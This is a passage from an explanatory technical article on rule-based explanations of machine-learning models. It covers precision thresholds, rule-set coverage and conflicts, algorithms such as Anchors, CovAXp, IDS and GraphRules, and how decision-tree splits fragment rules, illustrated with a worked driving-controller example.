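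A rule that passes this check can still be longer than necessary. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues give an example with nine cases and five yes/no features, in which CovAXp returns a rule with four conditions. Removing any one of them would let in an exception, but a different rule with only three conditions also has no exceptions. This shorter rule covers two of the nine cases, compared with one for the four-condition rule.

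In practice, CovAXp's rules were usually close to the shortest possible length. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues tested it on random forests trained on 35 datasets, with ten cases from each. They compared the methods on the 322 cases that every method finished.

| | CovAXp | Shortest rule with no exceptions | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of conditions | 2.48 | 2.36 | 4.16 |
| Mean precision on the sample | 100% | 100% | 97% |
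| Mean recall on the sample | 13% | 10% | 26% |
| Mean time in seconds | 0.11 | 1.36 | 62 |

CovAXp is fast and its rules are short, but with the last three points of precision, they captured only half as many of the relevant cases as those from Anchors. The table again shows that length is a poor guide to coverage, since the method whose rules were longest on average had the highest recall. A few very long rules probably raised the average for Anchors, whose longest rule had 54 conditions.

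The 100% precision follows from how CovAXp builds its rules. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues measured it on the same sample that CovAXp searched, so it is not a held-out estimate.

Users can set CovAXp to allow some exceptions to get a shorter rule. With this setting, its rules were shorter than those from Anchors on 30 of 34 datasets. The setting controls the true negative rate, the share of cases with other outputs that the rule excludes. This rate can be high even when precision is poor. A braking rule with a true negative rate of 96% would cover 32 of the 800 decisions in which the controller did not brake. If the rule also covered 100 of the 200 braking decisions, its precision would be 100/132, or 76%.

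### Scores that combine precision and coverage

Programs that learn rules from data usually score candidates instead of setting a minimum precision. Precision alone is a bad score. Fürnkranz and Flach (2005) point out in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning* that adding conditions can always narrow a rule until it covers a single correct case and scores perfectly. Three common alternatives give some credit for covering more cases.

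**Weighted relative accuracy** is coverage × (precision − base rate). A rule scores high when its precision is well above the base rate and it covers many cases. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2010) credit the measure to Lavrač and colleagues (1999).

**The m-estimate** is (N(A, y) + m × base rate) / (N(A) + m), where m is the number of imaginary cases. It is RCProb's formula with the base rate in place of the ensemble's probability. Rapp, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2019), in *On the Trade-off Between Consistency and Coverage in Multi-label Rule Learning Heuristics*, note that it equals precision when m is 0 and ranks rules increasingly like weighted relative accuracy as m grows.

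**FOIL gain**, named after Quinlan's 1990 rule learner, scores the step from a rule A to a longer rule A′. It multiplies the number of correct cases the longer rule keeps by the increase in log precision: N(A′, y) × [log₂ precision(A′) − log₂ precision(A)].

Suppose 100 of the controller's 400 right turns happened at speeds of 10 or below. The table shows how the scores differ for three rules that predict "steer right", which has a base rate of 40%. The m-estimate uses m = 10.

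| Rule | Precision | Coverage | Weighted relative accuracy | m-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 80% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20 | 100% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 10 | 100% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.95 |

Both scores rank the middle rule first. Weighted relative accuracy ranks the broad rule, which makes some errors, above the narrow rule, which makes none. The m-estimate reverses that order, but would not if m were above about 71.

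FOIL gain helps identify irrelevant conditions. Adding "v ≤ 20" to "x ≤ 0" gives a gain of 400 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 129. Adding "x ≤ 0" to the braking rule "v > 20" gives a gain of 100 × log₂(1/1), which is 0, because precision does not change. In a small sample, though, an irrelevant condition can have a positive gain by chance.

Rapp and colleagues tested how the choice of m affects whole models. They generated at least 300,000 candidate rules for each of eight datasets and tried 20 values of m. Small positive values of m, combined with a strict filter on the chosen rules, produced models with higher precision on new data than choosing rules by precision alone. Precision alone probably did worse because it favoured narrow rules that were precise on the training data by chance.

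### Choosing τ from the costs of error

The right minimum depends on how much worse a wrong explanation is than none. Suppose a correct explanation costs nothing, a wrong one costs w, and having no explanation costs s. If a rule has precision p, relying on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)w per case. This is no more than s when

p ≥ 1 − s/w,

so the break-even value of τ is 1 − s/w.

An engineer who has to find out why the controller made a certain decision might spend 10 minutes reading logs if she has no rule, and lose 200 minutes looking for the fault in the wrong place if she has a wrong one. A rule then saves her time on average only if its precision is above 1 − 10/200, or 95%. If a wrong rule wasted only 50 minutes, the break-even precision would be 80%. The usual setting of 95% therefore counts a wrong explanation as 20 times as bad as none, which may be far too strict for casual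 exploration and too lenient for a safety investigation.

The widest rule that meets this minimum precision can still be a poor choice. If each error loses the engineer 50 minutes and each log takes 10 minutes to read, the rule "x ≤ 0, so steer right" just passes at 80% precision. Over 500 decisions, it saves 5,000 minutes of reading logs, but its 100 errors lose 5,000 minutes, so the engineer gains nothing. Adding "v ≤ 20" reduces coverage to 400 decisions but removes all the errors, which saves 4,000 minutes.

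The total saving is proportional to coverage × (precision − τ). This has the same form as weighted relative accuracy, with τ in place of the base rate, and is one of a family of cost-weighted scores described by Fürnkranz and Flach. Under this score, an extra condition is worth adding exactly when the rule's precision on the cases it would drop is below τ. That precision is 0% for "v ≤ 20", which should be added, and 100% for "x ≤ 0" in the braking rule, which should be left out. Setting a fixed minimum precision for the whole rule can miss a condition worth adding, because a large group of correct cases can offset a smaller group in which the rule always fails.

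When an output is common, the empty rule can meet the precision threshold. At τ = 75%, this happens for "do not brake", and the search would return an explanation with no conditions. Also requiring rules to be more precise than the base rate prevents this.

### Close to a decision boundary

Some decisions have no broad rule that is precise enough, whatever the search method. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive if it contains at least three words of praise, and Anchors makes variants by deleting each word outside the rule with a probability of one half. For a review with exactly three words of praise, a rule that contains two of them is right only half the time, because the third is deleted from half the variants, so Anchors has to include all three in the rule.

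For a review with 11 words of praise, a rule containing any one of them is precise enough. With that word kept, the model's output changes only if fewer than two of the other ten remain, which happens in about 1% of variants. Anchors will return a short rule, but the choice of word is arbitrary. The rule can also mislead, because the model will not classify a new review with that word and no other praise as positive.

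The man with the nine-condition income rule is close to a boundary in this sense. The model gave only a 57% probability that he earns more than $50,000, and the rule uses nine of his 12 recorded features. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that very rare outputs can lead to similarly narrow rules.

They also point out that a rule that matches a case exactly is always precise enough, so the search always has something to return. This is true only if the conditions can fix exact values. Suppose the controller brakes at a speed of 21, but the only condition that fits is "15 < v ≤ 25". If half of the decisions in that range were made at 20 or below, the rule is right half the time, and no condition on lane offset will help. Lopardo and colleagues mention two methods that address this. Delaunay and colleagues choose ranges that separate cases with different outputs, and Amoukou and Brunel work with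 continuous features directly.

Lowering τ near a boundary makes it easier to find a rule but doesn't make the model easier to predict. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using LIME instead, their earlier method, which gives each feature a weight for or against the prediction. They warn that people may apply the weights to cases where the weights no longer hold. A counterfactual rule like those LORE produces may be more useful. If the car brakes at a speed of 21, the most informative explanation is probably that it would have steered at 20 or less.

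## Choosing a set of rules that covers enough cases

A single rule leaves most of a model's decisions unexplained. Adding the rules with the highest individual scores may not help, because they may all describe the same cases. For the driving controller, "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20", "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 19" and "x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 18" all predict right turns with 100% precision. Together they cover 400 of the 1,000 decisions, the same 400 that the first covers alone, and the other 600 go to the fallback.

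Rules that cover different cases can still make a poor set if they conflict where they overlap. For example, the rules "x ≤ 0, so steer right", "x > 0, so steer left" and "v > 20, so brake" are each at least 80% precise, and together they cover every decision. But each of the 200 decisions made above a speed of 20 satisfies two rules with different outputs, and the rules alone don't determine which one to believe.

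### Coverage of a whole set

The coverage of a rule set is the share of cases that satisfy at least one of its rules. If cover(r) is the set of cases that satisfy rule r, the rule set's coverage is the size of the union of these sets divided by n, the number of cases in the population. Suppose that, in a population of 1,000 decisions, the rule "x ≤ 0, so steer right" covers 500, the rule "v > 20, so brake" covers 200, and 100 decisions satisfy both. Together the rules cover 500 + 200 − 100 = 600 decisions, or 60%.

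How much a rule adds depends on which rules are already in the set.

| Rules already in the set | New cases from adding "v > 20, so brake" |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| x ≤ 0, so steer right | 100 |
| x ≤ 0, so steer right; x > 0, so steer left | 0 |

Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns submodular. Let f(S) be the number of cases that the set S covers, and let T be a larger set that contains all the rules in S. For any rule r outside T,

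f(S ∪ {r}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {r}) − f(T).

This is true because any case that r adds to T's coverage satisfies no rule in T, so it satisfies no rule in S either, and r would add it to S's coverage too.

With 1,000 candidate rules, there are more than 10^23 possible sets of ten, which is too many to try. A greedy method instead repeatedly adds the rule that covers the most new cases. Because coverage is submodular, a greedy set of k rules is certain to reach at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k of the best possible coverage for that many rules, which is never less than 63%. The greedy set isn't always the best one. Suppose two rules cover 50 cases each, with no overlap, and a third covers 30 cases from each of those groups. With a limit of two rules, the greedy method starts with the third rule and ends with 80 cases, while the first two rules would have covered all 100.

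The last row of the table shows the danger of maximizing coverage alone. The braking rule adds no cases there, so the method would leave it out, even though it is the only rule that predicts braking. Requiring every rule to be at least 95% precise solves this. Of the steering rules, only those with "v ≤ 20" then qualify. They cover 400 decisions each, and the braking rule adds another 200.

### Sequential covering

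Older programs such as CN2 and RIPPER avoid repetition through sequential covering, which removes the cases each rule covers before searching for the next rule. RIPPER (Cohen, 1995) grows each rule by adding conditions with a high FOIL gain, then prunes it.

After cases are removed, the next rule may be precise only on the cases that remain. Suppose the program finds "v > 20, so brake" first and removes those 200 decisions. Among the 800 that remain, "x ≤ 0, so steer right" is 100% precise, so the program doesn't add "v ≤ 20". The two rules work as an ordered list with the braking rule first, but in an unordered set they conflict in 100 cases.

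RIPPER also normally produces no rules for the most common output, which it uses as the fallback. This can be reasonable when there are only two outputs. If the question is whether the controller brakes, the rule "v > 20, so brake" with the fallback "do not brake" is always right, although the rule covers only 20% of cases. With more outputs, or a less complete set of rules, the reader learns much less when no rule applies.

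Running RIPPER once for each output avoids this. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) did so in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* to describe programs that had learned by trial and error to play Pac-Man or drive on a simulated highway. For each action, they used the situations in which the program took it as positive examples and all others as negative examples. They multiplied FOIL gain by an estimate of how much each feature mattered to the program, and afterwards discarded rules with low precision or coverage. They also learned rules for actions the program avoids, such as moving north into a wall. The rules deliberately describe only part of the program's behaviour. Because each action has its own search, a new situation can still satisfy rules for two different actions.

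### Interpretable decision sets

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec's method, interpretable decision sets (IDS), chooses all the rules together. It starts with a large pool of candidates and looks for the subset with the highest total score. Filip and Kliegr (2019), in *PyIDS*, describe the seven parts of this score in plain terms. The score rises when

- the set has fewer rules;
- the rules have fewer conditions in total;
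- rules with the same output overlap less;
- rules with different outputs overlap less;
- more of the possible outputs have at least one rule;
- the rules cover fewer cases incorrectly;
- at least one rule correctly covers more of the cases.

The user gives each part of the score a weight. The weighted score is submodular, but unlike with coverage, adding a rule can lower it, because the new rule may overlap with others or make errors. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore use a search that adds and removes rules and is guaranteed to reach at least two fifths of the best possible score. Because this guarantee applies to the weighted score, a set can score well and still leave many cases uncovered if the weights favour short rules with few errors.

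Setting the weights is difficult because, as Filip and Kliegr point out, the seven parts have different scales, so a weight doesn't translate directly into a certain amount of coverage, for example. Users can instead set limits, such as a maximum number of rules, and have a program search for weights that satisfy them. But the search is partly random, and they found that repeated runs could return quite different sets. Their version was much faster than the original but still could not handle some larger datasets.

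### Making coverage the goal

Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, turn the problem around. They maximize the coverage of the set and treat everything else as a limit:

- each rule must have a precision of at least α;
- each rule may have at most δ conditions, a number they call its width;
- the set may have at most γ rules;
- the overlap rate between any two rules may be at most β.

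The overlap rate of rule A with rule B is the share of A's cases that also satisfy B. Swapping the two rules can change the rate. All cases covered by "v > 20 and x ≤ 0" satisfy "v > 20", but only half of the cases covered by "v > 20" satisfy the longer rule.

Their main algorithm, GraphRules (GRA), works as follows:

1. Discard every candidate with a precision below α or more than δ conditions.
2. Build an overlap graph, in which each remaining candidate is a point. Draw an arrow from A to B if the overlap rate of A with B is above β.
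3. Choose the candidate that covers the most cases.
4. Delete it from the graph, along with every candidate that has an arrow pointing to it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the set has γ rules or the graph is empty.

Step 4 removes rules that mostly repeat the one just chosen. Checking the arrows in one direction is enough because GRA chooses broad rules first, and the cases two rules share make up a smaller fraction of the broader rule's cases than of the narrower one's.

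Suppose we run GRA on the controller with α = 95%, δ = 2, γ = 3 and β = 60%. The candidates are the two broad steering rules, their longer versions with "v ≤ 20", the braking rule "v > 20", and the two halves of that rule, which add "x ≤ 0" and "x > 0". The broad steering rules are 80% precise, so GRA discards them. The graph has two arrows, one from each half of the braking rule to the whole rule. GRA chooses the two longer steering rules and then "v > 20", and this last choice removes both halves. The three chosen rules cover every decision with no errors or overlap.

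GRA can only choose from the candidates it is given. Antony and colleagues took their candidates from the leaves of an ensemble of decision trees. If the only tree for the controller splits on lane offset first, its leaves contain the braking rule only as two halves. With a limit of three rules, GRA would choose both steering rules and one half of the braking rule, and coverage would fall to 90%.

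Antony and colleagues also offer a guarantee. If d is the smallest number of arrows pointing to any chosen rule, they state that GRA reaches at least

1 − (1 − (1 − β) / (γ(1 + dβ)))^γ

of the best possible coverage. Their proof assumes that each new rule shares at most a fraction β of its cases with all the earlier rules combined, but the algorithm only compares rules in pairs. Suppose GRA has already chosen two rules that cover 100 different cases each. A third rule covers 98 cases, half of them from each group. Its overlap rate with either rule is 50%, so it passes at β = 60%, yet it adds nothing. Many such rules in a row can push coverage below the guaranteed level. Ranking candidates by the number of new cases they cover, as the ordinary greedy method does, would avoid choosing them.

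A second algorithm, GDY, replaces the strict limit on overlap with a penalty for average overlap. Its running time grows almost linearly with the number of candidates, whereas GRA compares every pair of them.

### The comparison on twelve datasets

Antony and colleagues compared both algorithms with IDS, RIPPER and DefragTrees, a method that merges neighbouring regions of a tree ensemble. Ten of the datasets are public benchmarks, and two come from cognitive tests of people at Alzheimer's research centres. Accuracy in the table is the share of test cases that the rule set, including its fallback, classified correctly.

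| Average over 12 datasets | GRA | GDY | DefragTrees | IDS | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test coverage | 97% | 91% | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| Test accuracy | 85% | 84% | 76% | 82% | 80% |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Number of rules | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The paper claims a gain in coverage of more than 2.5 times over the next best algorithm, IDS, which came next in accuracy. DefragTrees already covered 90% of cases, so the gain over it is seven percentage points for GRA and one for GDY. But DefragTrees had the lowest accuracy of the five algorithms, and its longest rules had more than twice as many conditions on average, with 23 on a spam dataset.

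GRA, by contrast, achieved its coverage with little loss of accuracy or brevity. It had the highest average accuracy of the rule-based methods, and its rules were as short as those from IDS, which received the same candidates. A random forest did two or three points better than GRA on four of the twelve datasets.

The results for IDS show that accuracy can hide low coverage. On Adult, a dataset about income, its rules covered only 6% of test cases, but the set as a whole was 81% accurate. The rules can account for at most six of those 81 points, so the fallback supplied at least 75. GRA had nearly the same accuracy on this dataset, 82%, but its rules covered 90% of it.

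The 35% average is hard to reconcile with the original IDS paper, where at least 78% of cases satisfied exactly one rule. The two papers used different datasets and generated candidates differently, and the weights may also have differed. Even within the 2026 comparison, IDS's coverage ranged from 6% on Adult to 89% on one of the Alzheimer's datasets. The low average may therefore reflect the tuning of IDS as much as the method itself. RIPPER's 31% is also less surprising because RIPPER normally leaves the most common output to the fallback.

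GRA's rules can have high coverage and still be too imprecise for some purposes. Antony and colleagues tried values of α from 60% to 95%, and the averages suggest that the chosen rules were right in about 84% to 88% of the cases they covered. These figures compare the rules with true labels, so precision could be higher if the same algorithm described another model's outputs.

### When the precision threshold is too strict

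Raising α shrinks the pool of candidates and eventually leaves too few to cover the population. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) reports an extreme case from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Liu trained eight neural networks on each of two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot).

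Liu divided each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges. A rule specifies one range for every measurement and predicts an action. Liu kept only rules with enough support and a minimum precision, which Liu calls confidence. Liu then used the combined rules of several networks to control the task, and used an average of the networks where no rule applied.

With a minimum precision of 90%, so few rules qualified that the fallback made all the held-out decisions. The task score therefore measured only the fallback's performance. Liu lowered the minimum to 70%, required each rule to have at least eight supporting cases, and started recording every use of the fallback. The rules then covered 98.3% of decisions on CartPole and 95.7% on Acrobot.

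Liu tried only these two settings and describes the choice as exploratory, so we do not know whether 80% would have worked. The 90% trial also appears to come from a pilot with two networks, while the later results combine eight, so some of the extra coverage may come from the additional networks. A better way to choose the threshold would be to hold everything else fixed, measure coverage at several values, and find where coverage starts to fall sharply.

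The way Liu collected the rules may also have made 90% precision hard to reach. During training, the networks sampled actions at random according to the probabilities they assigned to them. If a network chooses an action 75% of the time in some situation, a rule that predicts that action there can't be expected to reach 90% precision, however well its conditions are chosen.

The study also shows diminishing returns across networks. On CartPole, the eight networks produced 921 rules but only 193 different combinations of ranges. One network's rules covered 60% of these combinations on average, and the other seven together added the remaining 40%.

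### Conflicts

A case counts as covered even when the rules that apply to it disagree. On Acrobot, 89.2% of Liu's decisions involved rules that predicted different actions, compared with 0.4% on CartPole. Most actions on Acrobot therefore depended on how ties were broken. The lowest possible score on the task is −500. Following the most precise rule scored −443, while picking one of the applicable rules at random scored −187.

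Liu traced this odd result to the random actions used in training. With the rules rebuilt from the action each network rated highest, following the most precise rule scored −142 and picking at random scored −234. The share of conflicts hardly changed, at 87.6%. The rules come from eight networks, so two rules can conflict even if each describes its own network perfectly.

Conflicts also occur among rules that describe a single model. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, study what they call negative overlap, which exists when some possible input satisfies two rules with different outputs. They use a logic solver to check whether any input can satisfy all the conditions of both rules while remaining consistent with known facts about the data, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above $50,000. The solver can also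 check whether any possible input satisfies none of the rules, which shows whether the fallback is ever needed.

For the controller, "x ≤ 0, so steer right" and "v > 20, so brake" overlap, because a car can have x = −1 and v = 25. Adding "v ≤ 20" to the steering rule removes the overlap. Two rules overlap unless they have incompatible conditions on the same feature or known facts rule the overlap out. Short rules about different features therefore almost always overlap, so a strict limit on width can make conflicts more likely.

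Siala and colleagues looked for negative overlap in rules from two existing programs. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped in rule sets from Orange, a general data analysis program, compared with 99% in those from Boomer. Boomer's result is expected because it makes predictions by adding up the votes of many rules, which are supposed to apply together. A reader therefore cannot rely on any one of its rules alone.

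They also applied the test to Anchors, using the three datasets from the original Anchors paper and four kinds of model. They generated a rule for each case in the validation data and compared pairs of rules that had different outputs. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of these pairs overlapped. Each rule was meant to explain one decision, so anyone who combines the rules into a description of the whole model will need a way to choose between those that conflict.

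These percentages count pairs of rules, not cases, and a pair counts even if no real case ever satisfies both rules. They can therefore be much higher than the share of decisions in which a conflict actually occurs. Precision puts a limit on that share. When two rules with different outputs apply to the same case, at least one must be wrong, so the number of shared cases cannot exceed the two rules' errors combined:

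shared cases ≤ N₁(1 − p₁) + N₂(1 − p₂),

where N₁ and N₂ are the rules' supports and p₁ and p₂ their precisions, all measured on the same cases against the same outputs. For "x ≤ 0, so steer right" and "v > 20, so brake", the limit is 500 × 20% + 200 × 0% = 100, which is exactly the number of conflicts. Two rules that are each 95% precise with 200 cases can share at most 20. Raising precision therefore reduces conflicts as well as errors, as long as enough rules survive to cover the population.

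### What to report

It takes several figures to describe a rule set adequately. Liu argues that a score for combined rules is incomplete without the rates of coverage, conflict and fallback. A report should also give the number of rules and their width, since they determine how much a person has to read. The lowest precision in the set is useful too, because an average can hide one bad rule. Precision and the other rates should all be measured on the same held-out population.

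The table applies this to four rule sets for the controller. The first contains the three one-condition rules from the start of this section, with conflicts resolved in favour of the more precise rule. The second contains only the braking rule. The third adds the two steering rules with "v ≤ 20", and the fourth comes from the tree that splits on lane offset first.

| Measure | Three one-condition rules | Braking rule only | Braking and precise steering rules | Four rules from the tree |
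|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest precision of any rule | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Union coverage | 100% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Cases with a conflict | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cases decided by the fallback | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Number of rules | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Width of the longest rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The fallback usually handles only the cases that no rule covers, but its share is higher if it also settles conflicts between rules. The first set would then send 20% of cases to the fallback, even though its rules cover every case. The last two sets differ only in the number of rules.

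## How threshold splits turn one rule into many

The driving tree whose first split is on lane offset contains the braking rule twice. Standard learning algorithms still grow this tree because of how they choose thresholds.

### How an algorithm picks a threshold

Most programs that learn trees are greedy, which means that they take the best available split at each step and never revise it. They work as follows:

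1. List the possible cut points for every feature, usually the midpoints between neighbouring values in the data.
2. For each cut point, divide the cases into two groups and calculate how mixed the outputs are in each.
3. Keep the cut point that reduces the mixing most.
4. Repeat within each group, and stop when a group has only one output or the tree reaches a limit such as a maximum depth.

*Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017) describes the aim as reducing the tree's total impurity as quickly as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity,

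1 − Σ p(y)²,

where p(y) is the share of a group's cases with output y. This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with replacement, have different outputs. A group with only one output has an impurity of 0. The driving decisions are 40% right turns, 40% left turns and 20% braking, so their impurity is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64.

| Split | Impurity of the two groups | Average, weighted by size | Fall from 0.64 |
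|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| v = 20 | 0.50 and 0 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Splitting at v = 20 isolates the 200 braking decisions but leaves the other 800 decisions evenly divided between right and left. Splitting at x = 0 gives two groups that each have 400 turns in one direction and 100 braking decisions. The split at x = 0 lowers impurity more, so the algorithm makes it first. It then splits both groups at v = 20 and stops with four leaves that each have one output.

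The split at x = 0 checks only whether the feature x is positive. Dividing the fall in impurity among the three outputs helps show why this split is chosen over others. Each output contributes the squared change in its share, averaged over the two groups and weighted by their size.

| Output | Contribution at x = 0 | Contribution at v = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Steer right | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Steer left | 0.16 | 0.04 |
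| Brake | 0 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Braking makes up 20% of the decisions on each side of x = 0, so the sign test doesn't help predict it. The algorithm chooses the sign test only because it helps predict steering. Each rule predicts only one output, but the braking rules still include the sign test.

This result depends on how common braking is. Let b be the share of decisions that end in braking, with the rest divided equally between right and left. The sign test lowers impurity by (1 − b)²/2 and the speed test by 3b(1 − b)/2, so the sign test comes first only if b is below 25%. On a motorway where three in five decisions end in braking, the same algorithm would start with speed and produce three rules. The controller behaves identically in both places, so some of a rule set's complexity can come from the data rather than the model.

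Switching from Gini impurity to entropy, the main alternative, doesn't avoid the problem. Entropy falls by 0.80 bits with a split at x = 0 and by 0.72 bits with a split at v = 20, so the split at x = 0 still comes first. With entropy, the order changes when braking reaches about 23% of decisions.

### Later rules inherit earlier conditions

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relevance-Aware Rule* that every leaf of a tree inherits all the conditions above it, including those that contribute nothing to its prediction. The next table shows what happens to each of the four driving rules when we delete its condition on x.

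| Rule | Precision, before and after | Coverage, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer right | 100% → 50% | 40% → 80% |
| x > 0 and v ≤ 20, so steer left | 100% → 50% | 40% → 80% |
| x ≤ 0 and v > 20, so brake | 100% → 100% | 10% → 20% |
| x > 0 and v > 20, so brake | 100% → 100% | 10% → 20% |

The same sign test is essential to both steering rules and irrelevant to both braking rules, so the relevance of the threshold x = 0 can only be judged within a particular rule. Hong and colleagues define a condition's relevance as the change in a rule's precision when the condition is removed, and they distinguish it from the fall in entropy that led the algorithm to choose the split.

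They also explain why irrelevant conditions are likely when there are only two outputs. If a split makes an output more common in one group, it must make that output less common in the other. One of their examples starts with 100 cases, 70 of which have output A. A split creates a group of 70 cases in which 63 (90%) have output A, and a group of 30 in which only 7 (23%) do. If later splits isolate those 7 cases, their rule will predict A but will include a condition that made A less likely. That condition may be irrelevant, although it can also be necessary in combination with the later ones.

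Inherited conditions don't always make a rule longer. *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees* (2013) gives an example of a tree path that tests the feature lstat twice. The path requires lstat to be above 14.4 and later above 19.85, so the first condition is unnecessary. A reader can easily merge the two. An irrelevant condition on a different feature is harder to spot, because nothing in the rule shows that the prediction would be the same without it.

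When a split divides one rule into two, the two parts may have different thresholds. In the driving tree, the algorithm looks for the speed threshold separately on each side of x = 0, using different records. Suppose the controller's real threshold is slightly below 20. On one side, the fastest decision without braking might be at 19.6 and the slowest with braking at 20.8, which gives a midpoint of 20.2. On the other side, the two speeds might be 19.7 and 19.9, which gives 19.8. The reader then sees "x ≤ 0 and v > 20.2" and "x > 0 and v > 19.8", and may wrongly conclude that the controller starts braking at a higher speed on one side of the lane.

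### Why a better search is not enough

Splitting on speed first would fix the driving tree. But even programs that compare whole trees, instead of choosing one split at a time, can produce irrelevant conditions. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) found one in a small tree that such a program built to predict whether someone will play tennis. One path says that if humidity is high and the sky is overcast, the person will play. The tree predicts the same for every overcast day, so the humidity condition is irrelevant.

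For some models, a tree cannot avoid the problem. Izza and colleagues consider a model with four yes/no features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both "yes", or if features 3 and 4 are both "yes". Two rules with two conditions each describe it completely. A tree has to start with one feature, though, and if it starts with feature 1, the rule about features 3 and 4 ends up in both branches:

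- feature 1 is "no", and features 3 and 4 are "yes";
- feature 1 is "yes", feature 2 is "no", and features 3 and 4 are "yes".

The second version has four conditions where two would do. The rules from this tree contain superfluous conditions, even though removing any of the tree's nodes would make it less accurate.

The number of repetitions grows quickly with more pairs of features. A pair can fail in two ways: its first feature is "no", or its first is "yes" and its second is "no". A tree that tests the pairs in order needs a separate branch for each way, so it contains the rule for the last of m pairs 2^(m−1) times. With ten features in five pairs, the tree has 16 versions of that rule, the longest with ten conditions.

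*Text Analysis Tools in Spoken Language Processing* calls this the replication problem and credits Pagallo and Haussler. It shows that a decision list for a similar model with five features needs only two lines and a default. The problem therefore comes from the tree structure, which sends every case down exactly one path.

Replication also makes the later splits less reliable. *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* (1994) described how a tree can separate cases that behave alike and cannot reunite them. Merging similar groups afterwards may be too late, because the program may already have chosen poor splits based on the smaller groups.

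### Each irrelevant sign test can double the number of rules

Suppose k irrelevant sign tests come before the useful condition. If each one divides the rule's cases in half, independently of the others, there are 2^k combinations of signs, and the tree produces a separate rule for each. Every rule keeps the original precision but has only 1/2^k of the original coverage and recall. For the braking rule, this gives:

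| Irrelevant sign tests | Braking rules | Conditions in each | Precision of each | Coverage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 5% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 100% | 2.5% |

Programs that extract rules often discard those with low coverage, partly because they are unreliable. With three irrelevant sign tests, a minimum coverage of 5% would delete all eight braking rules. None of the remaining rules would predict braking, even though a single condition predicts it perfectly. Changing the minimum precision wouldn't help, because each of the eight rules is 100% precise.

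The pieces can differ in size. If each sign is positive in 90% of braking decisions, the largest of the eight pieces contains 0.9³, or 73%, of those decisions and covers 14.6% of all decisions. This piece would pass the filter, and the reader would see a braking rule with three unnecessary conditions. If two features always have the same sign, testing the second sign creates no further split, so there are fewer than eight pieces.

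A greedy algorithm also won't always put the sign tests first. For example, a controller might use the signs of three features to choose among eight equally common steering actions, and brake whenever v is above 20. If braking makes up a fraction b of decisions, the first sign test lowers Gini impurity by (1 − b)²/8 and the speed test lowers it by 9b(1 − b)/8, so the sign test comes first only if b is below 10%. With k sign tests and 2^k equally common steering actions, the limit is 1/(2^k + 2), which is 25%, 17% and 10% for one, two and three tests.

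At a braking rate of 20%, the algorithm would test speed first for this controller and produce a single braking rule. The eight rules with 2.5% coverage would appear only if something else, such as a fixed feature order or a grid, put the sign tests first. At a braking rate of 8%, the greedy algorithm would test all three signs before speed, splitting one rule with 8% coverage into eight rules with 1% each. The 5% filter would keep the whole rule but delete all eight pieces. Rare outputs are therefore the most likely to lose their rules, and they are often the ones people most want explained, such as emergency braking.

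Limiting a tree's depth can similarly hide a rare output. If the tree for this controller stops after three splits, then of every 1,000 decisions, each of its eight leaves contains 115 steering decisions and 10 braking decisions. Every leaf predicts steering with 92% precision, so the tree never predicts braking. Authors often shorten trees to make them easier to read. For example, *ReShap* (2026) prints its trees only to a depth of three, although it evaluates the full versions.

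All of these figures come from arithmetic on invented controllers. No published study appears to have isolated the effect of sign tests at zero or measured how often they fragment rules in practice.

### What zero means

Whether a sign test makes sense depends on what zero stands for in the data.

| Feature | Zero | "Above zero" |
|---|---|---|
| Lane offset | The point where steering changes direction | The car should move left |
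| Standardised speed | The average speed in the data | Faster than average |
| Speed scaled to run from 0 to 1 | The lowest recorded speed | Any speed except the lowest |
| A yes/no feature stored as 1 or 0 | "No" | "Yes" |
| Output of many kinds of neuron | Inactive | Active |

Zero is sometimes a physical boundary. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the pole is upright when its angle is zero, as described in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025). The sign of the angle indicates which way the pole is leaning, which a controller needs to know to decide which way to push.

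Standardising a feature, a common procedure, subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, so zero becomes the average. If the average speed in the driving records is 14, a sign test on standardised speed splits the decisions at 14. Suppose 500 decisions are made at higher speeds, including all 200 that end in braking. The rule "above-average speed, so brake" then has 40% precision, because the controller's real threshold is 20. The same rule would refer to a different speed in a dataset with a different average.

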